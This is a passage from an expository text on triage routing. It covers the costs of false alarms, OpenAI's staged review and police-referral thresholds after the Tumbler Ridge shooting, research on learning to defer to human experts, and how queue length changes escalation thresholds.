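Many people would say there is no need to weigh missed cases against false alarms, because a needless check does no harm and a missed heart attack can kill. Some trauma research partly agrees. *Precision of field triage in patients brought to a trauma centre* holds that over-triage does not directly reduce patient safety, though it uses up staff and money and can leave an area short of ambulances. Designers of symptom checkers for the public seem to take a similar view. In the studies that Ashour and colleagues reviewed, these tools had sensitivities above 90% for urgent conditions but lower specificity, and so more over-triage.

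Anyone who wants a router, however, already accepts that false alarms have some cost. If over-triage cost nothing, C_false and the threshold would both be zero, and the service would escalate everybody without needing a router.

False alarms also burden the person escalated. Somebody with a pulled muscle who is told to go to an emergency department on a Saturday night faces a frightening journey, hours of waiting and blood tests, which may turn up a harmless oddity that leads to more tests. Setting one would put 1,980 callers a month at risk of something like this.

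False alarms can also harm other patients in ways besides making them wait longer. Gianola and colleagues note that sending people with minor injuries to trauma centres is associated with more adverse events among other patients there. False alarms could also make staff less attentive. Staff would see 21 of them for each real emergency under setting one, compared with 6 under setting two.

The objection is strongest where a human can quickly reverse a false alarm. *Triage Errors in Primary and Pre–Primary Care* notes that emergency departments may have high over-triage where rapid scans let staff downgrade patients soon after. A five-minute call from a nurse has a much lower C_false than an ambulance, so a service can set a low threshold for the call and a higher one for the ambulance.

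### When OpenAI refers an account to the police

OpenAI uses a staged system of this kind to look for ChatGPT users who may be planning violence. In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at a school, according to the authorities. OpenAI had flagged and banned the suspect's account in June 2025 but had not told the police.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes a review in stages. Automated tools, including classifiers and reasoning models, first scan what users write and how they behave. Trained staff then read each flagged conversation in context, and can dismiss it, ban the user or pass the case on. A small number of cases get a deeper investigation that uses structured criteria. OpenAI notifies the police when it finds "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

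The Tumbler Ridge account got past the first stages. *Closing the Reporting Gap* (Van Dort, 2026) says about a dozen employees reviewed the posts. Some urged managers to contact the Canadian police, according to The Decoder, citing the Wall Street Journal. OpenAI vice president O’Leary (2026) wrote to Canada's AI minister that the company had not made a referral because it had not identified "credible and imminent planning". The suspect opened a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the shooting.

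O'Leary also wrote that OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible, because a user planning violence may never mention a target, a means or a time. Under the new criteria, the company would refer the account. The change lowered the threshold for the last stage.

A miss at that stage can lead to many deaths. A false alarm can send armed officers to the home of someone who was writing a thriller or seeking help with violent thoughts. It also exposes a private conversation to the state, and may lead other troubled users to say nothing. A false alarm at the first stage takes only some minutes of a reviewer's time and causes a smaller loss of privacy, so that threshold can be far lower.

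Suppose investigators think an account has a 1 in 200 chance of leading to an attack. If a referral would certainly stop the attack, they should refer the account as long as an attack is more than 199 times as bad as a mistaken referral. Many people would agree that it is. But the police may not be able to stop it, and if a referral prevents only one attack in four, an attack has to be about 800 times as bad. In this case, according to Newsday, the suspect already had a history of mental-health contacts with the police, so it is hard to know what a referral would have changed.

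The lawsuits that followed partly concern whose costs OpenAI counted. Families of seven victims sued in April 2026. According to the AI Incident Database, they claim that OpenAI refused to alert the police because doing so would set a precedent for every user it found planning violence. Thirty more complaints followed in September (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). They allege that OpenAI's investigators judged the threat credible and recommended a referral, and that the team responsible for public relations overruled them. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that the head of that team was involved in the original decision, and denied that public relations plays any part in such decisions.

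If the allegation is true, OpenAI counted its own embarrassment in C_false, which would raise the threshold without making anybody safer. The lawsuits now give it a reason to lower the threshold. In general practice, false alarms are easier to notice than misses, but here a miss became international news, while only the user and the police may know about a mistaken referral. A company that responds only to the errors it gets blamed for could refer far too many people.

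Outsiders can't yet check whether that is happening. OpenAI's policy doesn't define "imminent and credible" as a probability, and it doesn't include the number of accounts that reach each stage or the number of mistaken referrals. British Columbia has also sued OpenAI in California, and the province's attorney general says the company refused to give the province the suspect's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*).

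## Training a model to know when to hand over

The thresholds in the previous section depend on a patient's risk and how harmful each of the two errors would be, but not on how well the human would handle the case. If a nurse is better than the router at sorting messages about chest pain but worse at sorting those about rashes, sending her every doubtful message will make some decisions worse. *Learning to defer* means training a model to choose, case by case, between its own answer and a human's.

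### The reject option

Researchers first gave models a *reject option*, which let them decline to answer, but did not consider who would answer instead. C. K. Chow worked out the basic rule in papers on character recognition in 1957 and 1970. The rule counts each refusal as a fixed fraction c of an error, so with c = 0.25, four refusals are as bad as one wrong answer. The model should refuse whenever its chance of being wrong is above c, which here means answering only when it is at least 75% confident.

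The fixed penalty for handing over a case assumes that the human does equally well on every case. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) proved in *Predict Responsibly* that the reject option is a special case of learning to defer in which this assumption holds, for example because the human is never wrong. They imagine a model that is poor at spotting melanomas without pigment and so passes them to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at spotting them, the model should answer despite its uncertainty.

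A model's confidence is sometimes enough to decide when it should hand over a case. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) studies models that pass cases to other models, and finds that confidence works well if the second model is equally likely to be wrong on every case. A more elaborate learned rule may also do no better if the second model's output is hard to predict. By the same reasoning, if nobody can tell in advance which messages a nurse will misjudge, the practice may as well use the reject option.

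### The rule for handing over

Let x be what the router knows about a case, y the right answer, h(x) the model's answer and m the human's. Let r(x) be 1 if the router hands the case over and 0 if it keeps it, and let c be the cost of asking, again counted in errors. The average loss of the whole system is

L(h, r) = E[(1 − r(x)) × 1{h(x) ≠ y} + r(x) × (1{m ≠ y} + c)],

where 1{…} equals 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. The system pays for the model's errors on the cases it keeps. On the others it pays for the human's errors and for asking.

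For a single case, keeping it has an expected loss of 1 − P(model right | x), and handing it over has an expected loss of 1 − P(human right | x) + c. The router should therefore hand over when

P(human right | x) − c > P(model right | x).

Suppose the model has a 70% chance of being right about a message, the nurse has a 90% chance, and the router deducts 10 percentage points for taking up her time. That leaves her at 80%, which is more than 70%, so the router should ask her. On another message, the model has a 60% chance and the nurse 55%. The router should leave that message to the model even without the deduction.

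The reject option wrongly hands over the second message instead of the first, because the model is less confident about the second. The table shows the results for 1,000 messages of each kind.

| Rule | Messages handed over | Errors | Errors plus cost of asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 0 | 700 | 700 |
| Hand over if confidence is below 65% | 1,000 | 750 | 850 |
| Hand over if confidence is below 75% | 2,000 | 550 | 750 |
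| Compare the model with the nurse | 1,000 | 500 | 600 |

If a practice's nurse had time for only 1,000 messages, giving her the ones the model was least sure of would lead to worse results than giving her none.

### Training the model and the hand-over rule together

The obvious way to apply the rule is to train one model to give the answer and another to predict whether the human will be right, then compare their confidence. But this trains the first model as though it had to handle every case. If it is small or short of data, much of its training goes toward cases that the human would have taken anyway.

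Madras and colleagues instead trained both the model's answers and the hand-over decisions to reduce the loss of the whole system. They tested this on criminal-justice records and health-insurance data with simulated decision-makers. One of these had extra information about each case, but the researchers reversed 30% of its decisions about one group (younger defendants or male patients), which left it less accurate overall than the model. The best system still used both the model and this decision-maker, handing over more cases from the group that the decision-maker judged reliably and fewer from the other.

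Counting errors gives a loss that jumps between 0 and 1, but the usual training methods need one that changes smoothly, so researchers train on a smooth substitute called a *surrogate loss*. A surrogate is *consistent* if minimising it, with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, produces the optimal rule. The surrogate that Madras and colleagues used was not consistent. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) tried a version of it on photographs of ten kinds of object, and the model learned never to hand over.

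Mozannar and Sontag supplied a consistent surrogate by treating "hand over" as one more label. A router that sorts messages into "today" and "can wait" would have three outputs, which a standard formula (the softmax) turns into positive shares s that add up to 1. For each training case the loss is

−log s(right label) − 1{m = y} × log s(hand over).

The first term raises the share of the right label, and the second raises the share of "hand over" only on cases the human got right. At the optimum, each label's share is its probability divided by 1 + P(human right), and the "hand over" share is P(human right) divided by the same number. For the first message above, with no penalty for asking, the shares are 0.70/1.9 = 0.37, 0.30/1.9 = 0.16 and 0.90/1.9 = 0.47. "Hand over" has the largest share, so the router asks the nurse. For the second message, the shares are 0.39, 0.26 and 0.35, so the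 router answers.

Joint training had the largest advantage over separate training when data were scarce. With 2,000 training photographs and a simulated expert who knew five of the ten categories, joint training reached 70.1% accuracy and separate training 62.3%. In a test using human annotators' labels for 5,000 images, joint training scored 96.3%, compared with 95.1% for separate training and 95.2% for the average annotator alone. The two methods performed about equally on tweets that might contain hate speech.

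The consistency guarantee is also less useful than it sounds, because real models are limited. Mozannar and Sontag built an artificial problem in which the model could draw only a straight line between categories and the expert already handled one group well. The consistent loss did no better there than separate training. An altered version, which did not reward the model for learning cases the expert got right, did better by 6.4 percentage points, but it lacks the guarantee.

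### Calibration, fixed models and several experts

A practice that subtracts a penalty from the nurse's chance of being right needs a reliable estimate of that chance. In Mozannar and Sontag's method, the estimate is the "hand over" share divided by 1 minus that share, which for the first message is 0.47/0.53, or about 90%. But the share can exceed one half, and a share of 0.6 implies that the nurse is right 150% of the time. Verma and Nalisnick (2022), in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, found such impossible values for 39.4% of 10,000 test images.

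To remedy this, they trained a separate yes-or-no output for each label and another for whether the expert is right, so every estimate lies between 0 and 1. The average gap between the expert's predicted and actual accuracy fell from 7.6% (after capping the impossible values at 100%) to 3.0%. Accuracy was as good as before or better.

Both methods had another weakness when asking the expert carried its own penalty. *Post-hoc Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues, 2022) showed that adding a fixed penalty for asking to the loss also rewards the model for giving some weight to wrong labels. If the right label is certain, the expert gets it wrong and the penalty is 0.1, a perfectly trained model with 100 possible labels would give the right one a share of only 10% and each of the others about 1%. With limited data, the model could easily confuse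 them. With two labels, the shares would be 92% and 8%. Triage systems usually have between two and five levels, so this flaw matters less for a router than for image recognition.

Narasimhan and colleagues first train a model without any penalty for asking the expert. They then estimate the model's chance of error and the expert's, and apply the hand-over rule afterwards using the current penalty. With this *post-hoc* rule, a practice could raise the penalty on a busy day without retraining anything. In a second version, they leave the model's answers fixed and train only the hand-over decision, which would suit a practice that buys its router from a company and can't alter it. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) deals only with fixed models.

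With several experts, the optimal rule is to find the one most likely to be right about the case and compare that person with the model, but training a model to do this is harder. Later researchers extended the surrogate losses by giving each expert an output. In *When More Experts Hurt*, Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) showed that with this approach, adding experts can lower accuracy. They added simulated experts on dog breeds to an image classifier one at a time. Each was 85% accurate on its own five breeds, 75% on other dogs and no better than chance on everything else. Each new expert added to the group's combined knowledge, but the accuracy of the classifier and of the whole system fell.

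The cause is that each share is now divided by 1 plus the sum of all the experts' chances of being right. For the first message, with one nurse, the two labels had shares of 0.37 and 0.16. With ten equally good nurses, the shares would be 0.07 and 0.03, and a model learning from limited data would find it harder to tell which label is right. Liu, Cao and colleagues reduce the problem by crediting only one expert per training case, the one the model currently rates highest among those who got it right. A practice could also avoid the problem by treating its nurses as a single average nurse, but it would then ignore differences in what each nurse is good at.

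### Experts whose skill changes

People's accuracy also changes during the day. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, cite a study in which 197 radiologists reading mammograms had a specificity of 82.7% in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning. In their version of the rule, the human's chance of being right depends on the time as well as the case.

A change in the human's accuracy changes a decision only if it crosses the model's accuracy. If the model is right 85% of the time and asking a radiologist has no downside, a radiologist whose accuracy falls from 92% to 80% should stop receiving cases, but one whose accuracy falls from 97% to 90% should still receive them.

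Mou and colleagues' system processes cases in order and uses a record of whether the expert was right about earlier cases, but the record covers only the cases it handed over. The researchers compared the system with ordinary learning to defer on three kinds of data. The first six rows of the table give accuracy and the last two give AUC.

| Data | Simulated expert | Ordinary | Drift-aware |
|---|---|---|---|
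| Photographs | Good, then a sharp decline | 90.4% | 93.7% |
| Photographs | Brief lapse | 91.5% | 93.7% |
| Photographs | Gradual rise and decline | 93.9% | 94.8% |
| Tweets | Steady decline | 90.7% | 92.1% |
| Tweets | Warm-up, then fatigue | 91.1% | 92.5% |
| Tweets | Improvement with practice | 93.0% | 93.9% |
| Chest X-rays | Working week, general | 0.792 | 0.836 |
| Chest X-rays | Working week, emergency department | 0.774 | 0.806 |

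These gains probably overstate what a hospital would see. The three accuracy patterns used for photographs came from real annotators, but Mou and colleagues chose them from 18 people, out of 2,571, whose accuracy had fallen by more than 10 percentage points during a session. For the X-rays, they took the weekly pattern from a study of trainee radiologists' reports and scaled it to the accuracy of practising radiologists. The resulting drift was too small to change the hand-over decisions, so they amplified it as what they describe as a stress test. The X-ray test is good evidence that the method can follow a large drift, but it doesn't show that radiologists' accuracy drifts that much.

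Most of the benefit also came from learning the usual pattern over time. Without any feedback on the expert's recent answers, accuracy on the photographs fell by at most 0.36 percentage points. A service whose staff tire in the same way every day could therefore get much of the gain by using only the time of day. Feedback helped more when the expert departed from the usual pattern, but a system that stops handing cases to a tired expert gets no more answers from her, so it can't detect that she has recovered. Mou and colleagues suggest handing her an occasional case to check. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) instead models the human's accuracy as depending on how much work she has already done, which matters most when the queue is long.

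### Learning from a few expert answers

All these methods require the human's answers to the training cases, and few services can ask a nurse to sort thousands of old messages. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) limits how often experts are consulted during training. In *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations*, Ramgolam, Carneiro and Chen (2025) start from a small set of answers. Their system learns from each expert's past decisions to predict whether that person will be right about a new case, creates artificial answers for the remaining cases, and trains the hand-over rule on those. It can also adapt to a new expert from 50 examples.

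They tested it with ten simulated experts, each of whom was perfect on about 80% of the categories and always wrong on the others.

| Images | Answers per expert | Model alone | Best combined system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 100 | 76.3% | 89.1% |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 100 | 90.4% | 93.2% |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 86 | 74.8% | 92.9% |

This looks practical, since a nurse could sort one hundred messages in about an afternoon. But the researchers deliberately used a weak model so that there would be something to gain from asking, and real nurses' mistakes don't divide neatly by category. Ramgolam and colleagues acknowledge that inconsistent answers in the small starting set can do disproportionate damage. A practice should expect such inconsistency from busy people sorting ambiguous messages.

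A system that hands cases to weak experts can do worse than the model alone. When each simulated expert knew only two of the ten kinds of object, the two better versions of the system scored 0.9 and 3.6 percentage points below the model, and two simpler methods scored about 12 points below it. The optimal rule would never do worse than the model, because it could keep every case. The losses came from misjudging when the experts would be right, so a practice should check that its combined system performs better than both the router alone and the nurses alone before using it.

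### Whether the theory fits triage

Learning to defer requires correct answers from a source other than the human the model defers to. Image collections include them, but a practice may have only the nurse's decisions. If the practice trains the router on those decisions as the correct answers, the nurse counts as always right, so the rule reduces to the reject option and the router can't learn that she tends to misjudge a certain kind of message. Later events such as hospital admissions are a better standard when the practice hears of them.

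Accuracy is also the wrong thing to compare when a miss is far worse than a false alarm. Suppose a router can mark a message "today" or "can wait", or ask a nurse to read it. The message has a 5% chance of being urgent, and a miss is as bad as 50 false alarms. The nurse catches 90% of urgent messages and correctly leaves 93% of the others to wait, so she would be right about messages like this 93% of the time. A router that always answered "can wait" would be right 95% of the time, so judged by accuracy alone, it should not ask the nurse.

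Measured in false alarms, the expected loss is 0.05 × 50 = 2.5 for "can wait", 0.95 for "today", and 0.05 × 0.10 × 50 + 0.95 × 0.07, or about 0.32, for the nurse's decision. The router should ask her as long as her time is worth less than 0.63 of a false alarm. Comparing the model with the human therefore still works in triage, provided that the comparison uses expected losses. Mozannar and Sontag set up their system loss to allow this, although they and most later researchers tested with plain accuracy or AUC.

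A greater difficulty is that clinicians treat patients as well as assess them. If a router assigns a 99% probability that a message describes a heart attack, a second opinion is very unlikely to change the classification, so under the rule the router should keep the case. But that patient needs a human sooner than anyone else in the queue. A practice can use learning to defer to decide who should do the sorting, but not to identify which patients would benefit most from an appointment.

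A designer could include the benefit of a contact in the loss by replacing the human's errors with the harm expected after a contact and the model's errors with the harm expected without one. The optimal rule would keep the same form, but it would be as hard to learn as any other estimate of benefit. Researchers can check both the model's answer and the expert's against the same photograph, but a patient's records show only what happened with a contact or what happened without one. The consistency proofs still hold, but using them requires training data that a practice's ordinary records don't contain.

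A fixed penalty per referral fails when patients share the same staff, because five minutes of a nurse's time are harder to spare on a busy Monday morning than on a quiet afternoon. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) lets the penalty depend on the queue, but assumes that the experts are always right. The best rule is still a threshold, but the threshold changes with the backlog. Post-hoc rules can adapt to this more easily than jointly trained ones, because they apply the penalty only after the model is trained.

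The loss also penalises an error equally whoever makes it. A nurse who wrongly decides that a patient can wait may still tell the patient which symptoms should make them ring back, but if the router wrongly puts a message on the slow list, perhaps nobody will look at it again. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) defines the penalty for using an expert as α × error + β, where β is the penalty for the asking itself. A practice whose nurses' mistakes tend to come to light in time could set α below 1, and the router would then ask the nurses more often.

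Before doing any of this, a practice needs to know how well its nurses sort the messages the router finds difficult. It could have them sort a few hundred of these without seeing the router's answers, then compare the nurses' answers and the router's with what later happened to the patients. The nurses should work as they would on a normal day, including phoning patients if they usually do, because a call can give them information the router doesn't have, such as that a patient sounds short of breath.

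## Routing when the humans are already busy

Once a queue has formed, over-triage does the most harm to urgent cases that the router wrongly marked as able to wait, because every false alarm goes ahead of them.

### How over-triage delays the cases a router misses

Suppose ten cases an hour arrive at a service with one clinician, who can handle twelve an hour. Arrival and handling times are random, with many short cases and a few long ones. The clinician takes escalated cases first but never interrupts a case she has started.

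Let λ be the number of arrivals per hour, μ the number she can handle per hour, ρ = λ/μ the load (here 10/12, or 83%) and f the share of cases that the router escalates. The average waits, in hours, are

escalated: (λ/μ²) / (1 − fρ)

not escalated: (λ/μ²) / [(1 − fρ)(1 − ρ)].

The term λ/μ² is the average time a new arrival waits for the clinician to finish the current case, here about 4.2 minutes. *Static vs accumulating priorities in healthcare queues under heavy loads* (2020) uses Cobham's general version of this formula. The table applies the formula to three router settings, each with an assumed sensitivity.

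| Cases escalated | Wait if escalated | Wait if not escalated | Assumed sensitivity | Average wait of urgent cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.5 min | 27 min | 60% | 13.6 min |
| 40% | 6.3 min | 37.5 min | 90% | 9.4 min |
| 90% | 16.7 min | 100 min | 99% | 17.5 min |

The last column uses the rule in *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms* (Thompson, Levine and colleagues, 2023), which multiplies the escalated wait by the sensitivity and the other wait by 1 minus the sensitivity, then adds the two.

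The average wait over all cases is 25 minutes in every row, the same as with no router, because the router changes the order of the work but not the amount. At the third setting, the router misses 1 urgent case in 100, compared with 10 in 100 at the second. But the person it misses waits 100 minutes, four times as long as without a router, and the urgent cases it escalates wait 10 minutes longer than at the second setting.

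Urgent cases gain on average only if the router escalates a larger share of them than of all cases. A router that escalates 90% of all cases must therefore escalate more than 90% of urgent cases to do better than first come, first served.

Waiting times depend as much on the load as on the router. If arrivals rose from ten an hour to eleven, with 40% of cases escalated, the escalated cases would wait about 7 minutes, one minute longer than before, and the others would wait 87 minutes instead of 37.5. With only six arrivals an hour, the average wait without a router would be 5 minutes, so even a perfect router could save very little time.

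Thompson, Fergus and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time*, found this pattern at an American teaching hospital. The hospital had introduced software that moves CT scans with a suspected clot in the lung up the radiologists' list, and they compared 11,252 scans from before and after. In working hours, the average time to a first report on scans that did show a clot fell from 68.9 to 46.7 minutes. Outside working hours it fell from 44.8 to 42.0 minutes, which could easily be chance. Their queueing model, with three radiologists, predicted savings of about 30 and 2 minutes. With a fourth radiologist, it predicted almost no saving in working hours. The study was not randomised, and the researchers had to drop nearly a third of the scans because the recorded times were impossible. Still, the agreement with the model makes it likely that congestion explains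 the difference between the two periods.

AI triage can shorten the average wait while making some patients wait longer. *When AI Is Not Enough* (2025) notes that a prioritised list may delay scans marked negative, including those of ill patients whom the software has misclassified. *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (2025) adds that patients with urgent conditions that no software is set up to detect may also wait longer. A study that measures waits only for the condition a tool targets will miss delays for patients with other conditions.

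A service can protect cases it should have escalated but didn't by letting every case's priority grow with waiting time. If escalated cases gain three points a minute and others gain one, someone who has waited 45 minutes without being escalated ranks level with an escalated case that has waited 15. *High-Priority Expected Waiting Times in the Delayed Accumulating Priority Queue* (2020) applies such rules to waiting-time targets in Canadian emergency departments. It finds that these rules are the best choice except where strict priority already meets the targets or where even first come, first served fails to meet them.

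Another way to improve the order is to predict it directly. Kellogg Insight's *How a Different AI Approach Can Cut the Queue* (2026) describes research by Simrita Singh, Itai Gurvich and Jan Van Mieghem on reading X-rays. An algorithm that ranked patients directly from their images was significantly more efficient than one that identified the disease before ranking them.

### A threshold that follows the queue

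In the example above, the clinician eventually sees everybody. A router that can settle cases itself can also shorten the queue by handing fewer of them to humans.

Saketos and colleagues model a system in which cases arrive one at a time and a language model answers each with some level of confidence. The system either gives that answer or puts the case in a queue for a human expert. Its cost in each time step is

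c_hold × B + c_refer × A + c_wrong × (1 − A) × (1 − Y),

where B is the number of cases in the queue, A is 1 if the system hands over the new case and 0 if it doesn't, and Y is 1 if the model's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The system therefore pays for every wrong answer it gives, for every referral, and for every case that it keeps waiting.

The holding cost makes each decision depend on the queue. Let M(b) be the *marginal cost* of a referral when b cases are already waiting. It equals c_refer plus the expected rise in all future costs from having one more case in the queue. If h is the model's chance of being right at this level of confidence, giving its answer has an expected cost of c_wrong × (1 − h). The system should hand over the case when

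h < 1 − M(b)/c_wrong.

Suppose a wrong answer costs 100. When the marginal cost of a referral is 5, the system should refer every case in which the model is less than 95% likely to be right. If that cost rises to 30, the system should refer only the cases below 70%.

A fairly short queue can cause a change that large. Suppose a nurse reviews one message every five minutes, each referral costs 2.5 for her time, and each five minutes a message spends waiting or under review costs another 2.5. With nobody waiting, a referral costs 2.5 + 2.5 = 5. With ten messages ahead of it, a new message takes eleven five-minute periods, so referring it costs 2.5 + 11 × 2.5 = 30. The full cost would be higher, because the new message also delays any that arrive after it.

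If the router has an 85% chance of sorting a message correctly, it would send the message to the nurse at a quiet time. With ten messages waiting, it would sort the message alone, and it would missort about 15 of every 100 such messages.

A practice using this rule would again need to weight misses and false alarms separately. Saketos and colleagues model questions and answers, where a person who isn't referred gets an answer at once. In a practice, a patient whom the router wrongly leaves on the slow list waits longer than anyone in the nurse's queue, so the weight given to a miss has to include that wait.

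### How early overconfidence stops the learning

The rule requires knowing how often the model is right at each level of confidence. The system in the paper starts without this information and can learn it only from the cases it hands over, because only the expert's review reveals the right answer, and nobody checks the cases where the system gives the model's answer instead.

This can make an overestimate of the model's accuracy permanent. Suppose the model is right 70% of the time at some level of confidence and the threshold is 85%, so the system should hand these cases over. The model has a 17% chance of getting the first five right. A system that relies on the plain average would then estimate the accuracy at 100% and stop handing over such cases. It would receive no more reviews at that level, so its estimate would stay at 100% however many wrong answers the model gave. Each case would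 cost 30 on average, instead of 15 for a referral.

*Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) studies a similar problem on social media platforms, where human reviewers judge only the posts that a filter sends them. A backlog of posts also delays the verdicts the filter learns from.

Saketos and colleagues counter the trap with a pessimistic estimate, roughly the lowest accuracy compatible with the reviews so far. If all n reviews have found the model right, the estimate is (T × ln T)^(−1/n), where T is the total number of decisions the system will make. With T at 100,000, five correct answers give an estimate of only 6%, so the system keeps handing over cases. The model would need 86 correct answers in a row to push the estimate past 85%, and a model that is right 70% of the time has practically no chance of doing that.

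The drawback is that the system refers cases unnecessarily where the model is accurate. If the model is right 95% of the time at a given confidence level, the system would need roughly 275 reviews before its estimate of that accuracy passed 85%.

The researchers tested the method on sets of exam questions with small language models from the Qwen family. The model answered each question 20 times, and its confidence was the share of answers that agreed. The penalty was 1 for a wrong answer, 0.25 for a referral, and 0.03 for each time step in the queue. The table gives results for one of the models over 100,000 questions. Each figure is the extra penalty compared with a system that knew the true accuracies from the start, so 100 is as bad as 100 additional wrong answers.

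| Rule | School mathematics | Competition mathematics | Medical exams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic estimate | 100 | 424 | 100 |
| Pessimistic estimate, less cautious version | 35 | 108 | 40 |
| Plain average | 426 | 1,057 | 2,237 |
| Confidence taken at face value | 256 | 232 | 2,579 |
| Learning that ignores the queue | 224 | 7,647 | 7,611 |

Taking the model's confidence at face value did fairly well in competition mathematics, where confidence was a useful guide to accuracy. It did badly on the medical questions, where the model was right only 79% of the time even when all 20 answers agreed. The plain average depended heavily on early luck. With another model, the average's extra cost in competition mathematics ranged from 11 in the best run to 10,658 in the worst. Ignoring the queue did no harm when the expert could finish each case before the next arrived, but it added a lot to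 the cost when the expert was slow.

These are good results for the method, but the setting is much simpler than a clinic. The expert is always right, unlike a real nurse. The penalty for holding a case is the same for every case, so delaying a message about chest pain counts no more than delaying a repeat prescription. The questions come from fixed collections, so the model's accuracy never shifts as it might in a flu season.

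The trap doesn't depend on those simplifications. Any service that checks only the cases its router passes on could fall into it. A practice could reduce the danger without a new algorithm by having a nurse check a few randomly chosen messages from the slow list. Three a day would give about 60 checks in a month of 20 working days and use a small part of the practice's capacity.

### Workload limits, chatbots and tired staff

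A service can limit how much work each person gets instead of pricing the queue. In *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints*, Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026) give every human or model a fixed share of the cases. They prove that the best rule subtracts a *shadow price* from the expected accuracy of each human or model and picks the highest result. Suppose the nurse's shadow price is 20 percentage points and the router's is zero. A message that she would sort correctly 95% of the time and the router 80% goes to the router, because 75 is less than 80. If those figures were 90% and 60%, the message would go to her, because 70 is more than 60.

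Nobody knows the right penalty in advance, so the method keeps a running count for each person. If the nurse's share is 20%, every case she gets adds 0.8 to her count and every case that goes elsewhere subtracts 0.2, down to a minimum of zero. The method then subtracts half the count from her expected accuracy, which lowers it by 40 percentage points right after her first case.

Wu and colleagues tested this on medical images, bank marketing records, exam questions and noisy photographs, usually with two models sharing the work. In the photograph test, one of the two was a human annotator. Their method made fewer errors in every test than random assignment with the same division of work. On the medical images, with the work split equally, the error rate was about 23%, compared with 16% for an optimistic benchmark that learned from all the test data in advance and had no workload limits.

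The limits also helped with learning. Because everyone with a share keeps receiving cases, a simple method that always used its current best estimates did about as well as one that deliberately experimented. But the researchers assume that the right answer becomes known after every case, which is rarely true in triage. Fixed shares don't protect staff from a surge. A nurse with a 20% share gets 40 messages on a day when 200 arrive and 60 on a day when 300 arrive.

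Montanari, Scarsini and Perchet (2026), in *Learning When to Automate*, control a chatbot and a human's queues together. Each request can go to the chatbot first, at a cost, and joins a human queue for its type if the chatbot fails or stays off. Their rule switches the chatbot on for a type of request when

importance × chatbot's success rate × number waiting ≥ V,

where V is a cutoff that balances the chatbot's cost against the backlog. With V at 16 and an importance of 2, the chatbot starts taking requests it can solve 80% of the time once ten are waiting. For requests it can solve only 25% of the time, it starts at 32. The human always works on the queue with the highest product of importance, length and speed of service.

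In simulations with five invented types of request, this rule did better than leaving the chatbot always on or always off, and better than the same rule with plain averages in place of optimistic estimates. The model fits a refund desk much better than a medical service. It counts only the people still waiting at the end, so it ignores long waits along the way. It also assumes that the system detects every chatbot failure. If the chatbot wrongly reassured somebody with chest pain, the conversation would count as a success and that person would never join the queue.

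*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* describes a method that learns by trial and error which cases are worth a tiring human's remaining attention, while keeping the human's share of the work between a lower and an upper limit. Its score is roughly the average accuracy over every possible split of the work between model and human. The results below compare it with the best rival on everyday photographs, using fatigue patterns that the methods were not specially trained for.

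| Simulated human | Best rival | Fatigue-aware method |
|---|---|---|
| Stays accurate | 77.3 | 79.7 |
| Normal fatigue | 71.6 | 76.2 |
| Rapid fatigue | 67.5 | 71.7 |

The method also kept its advantage on images of colon tissue when the simulated human's fatigue followed a decline measured in real mammogram readers, whose correct recalls fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings. This made the pattern of fatigue more realistic, but the decisions were still simulated. Every case tired the simulated humans equally, and they never recovered during a session, so the experiments can't show whether it would be better to give a tired nurse fewer cases or a break.

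### Choosing a rule for a busy day

Most services will choose between a fixed threshold, a fixed number of slots and a threshold that changes with the length of the queue. These options give different results when demand rises. Suppose the GP practice with 45 slots gets 300 messages on a Monday instead of its usual 200, and 30 of the senders need a clinician that day.

With the usual threshold and error rates, the router escalates 27 of the urgent patients and about 40 others. If the doctors took those 67 in order of arrival, they would reach about 18 of the urgent ones. If they took the patients with the highest scores first, they might reach 24. That would leave 22 escalated patients without a slot, three of them urgent. The practice would have their names and could phone them, send them to another service or call in another doctor.

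With a fixed number of slots, the router escalates only the 45 patients with the highest scores. The doctors see the same 45 patients, including the same 24 urgent ones, but all six remaining urgent patients are now on the slow list, and there is no list of people who should have been seen. This rule protects the doctors' working day but makes a shortage of doctors hard to notice, so the patients bear the risk without anyone having decided that they should.

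A threshold that changes with the length of the queue should have the lowest total cost if the practice has set the costs correctly. But two patients with the same symptoms could get different treatment because one wrote at eight and the other at half past ten. In one of Saketos and colleagues' simulations, a hundredfold increase in the cost of holding a case cut the average queue from 2.8 cases to 0.2. It also cut the share of cases handed over from 50% to 23%, and the accuracy of the answers people received fell from 91% to 81%.

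A practice could therefore keep a fixed threshold for symptoms such as chest pain, however long the queue, and have doctors take the highest scores first. For requests where a mistake does little harm, it could let the threshold change with the length of the queue. It should also record the threshold every hour, so managers can see when patients face more risk because there aren't enough staff.

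## When people change what they say in order to reach a human

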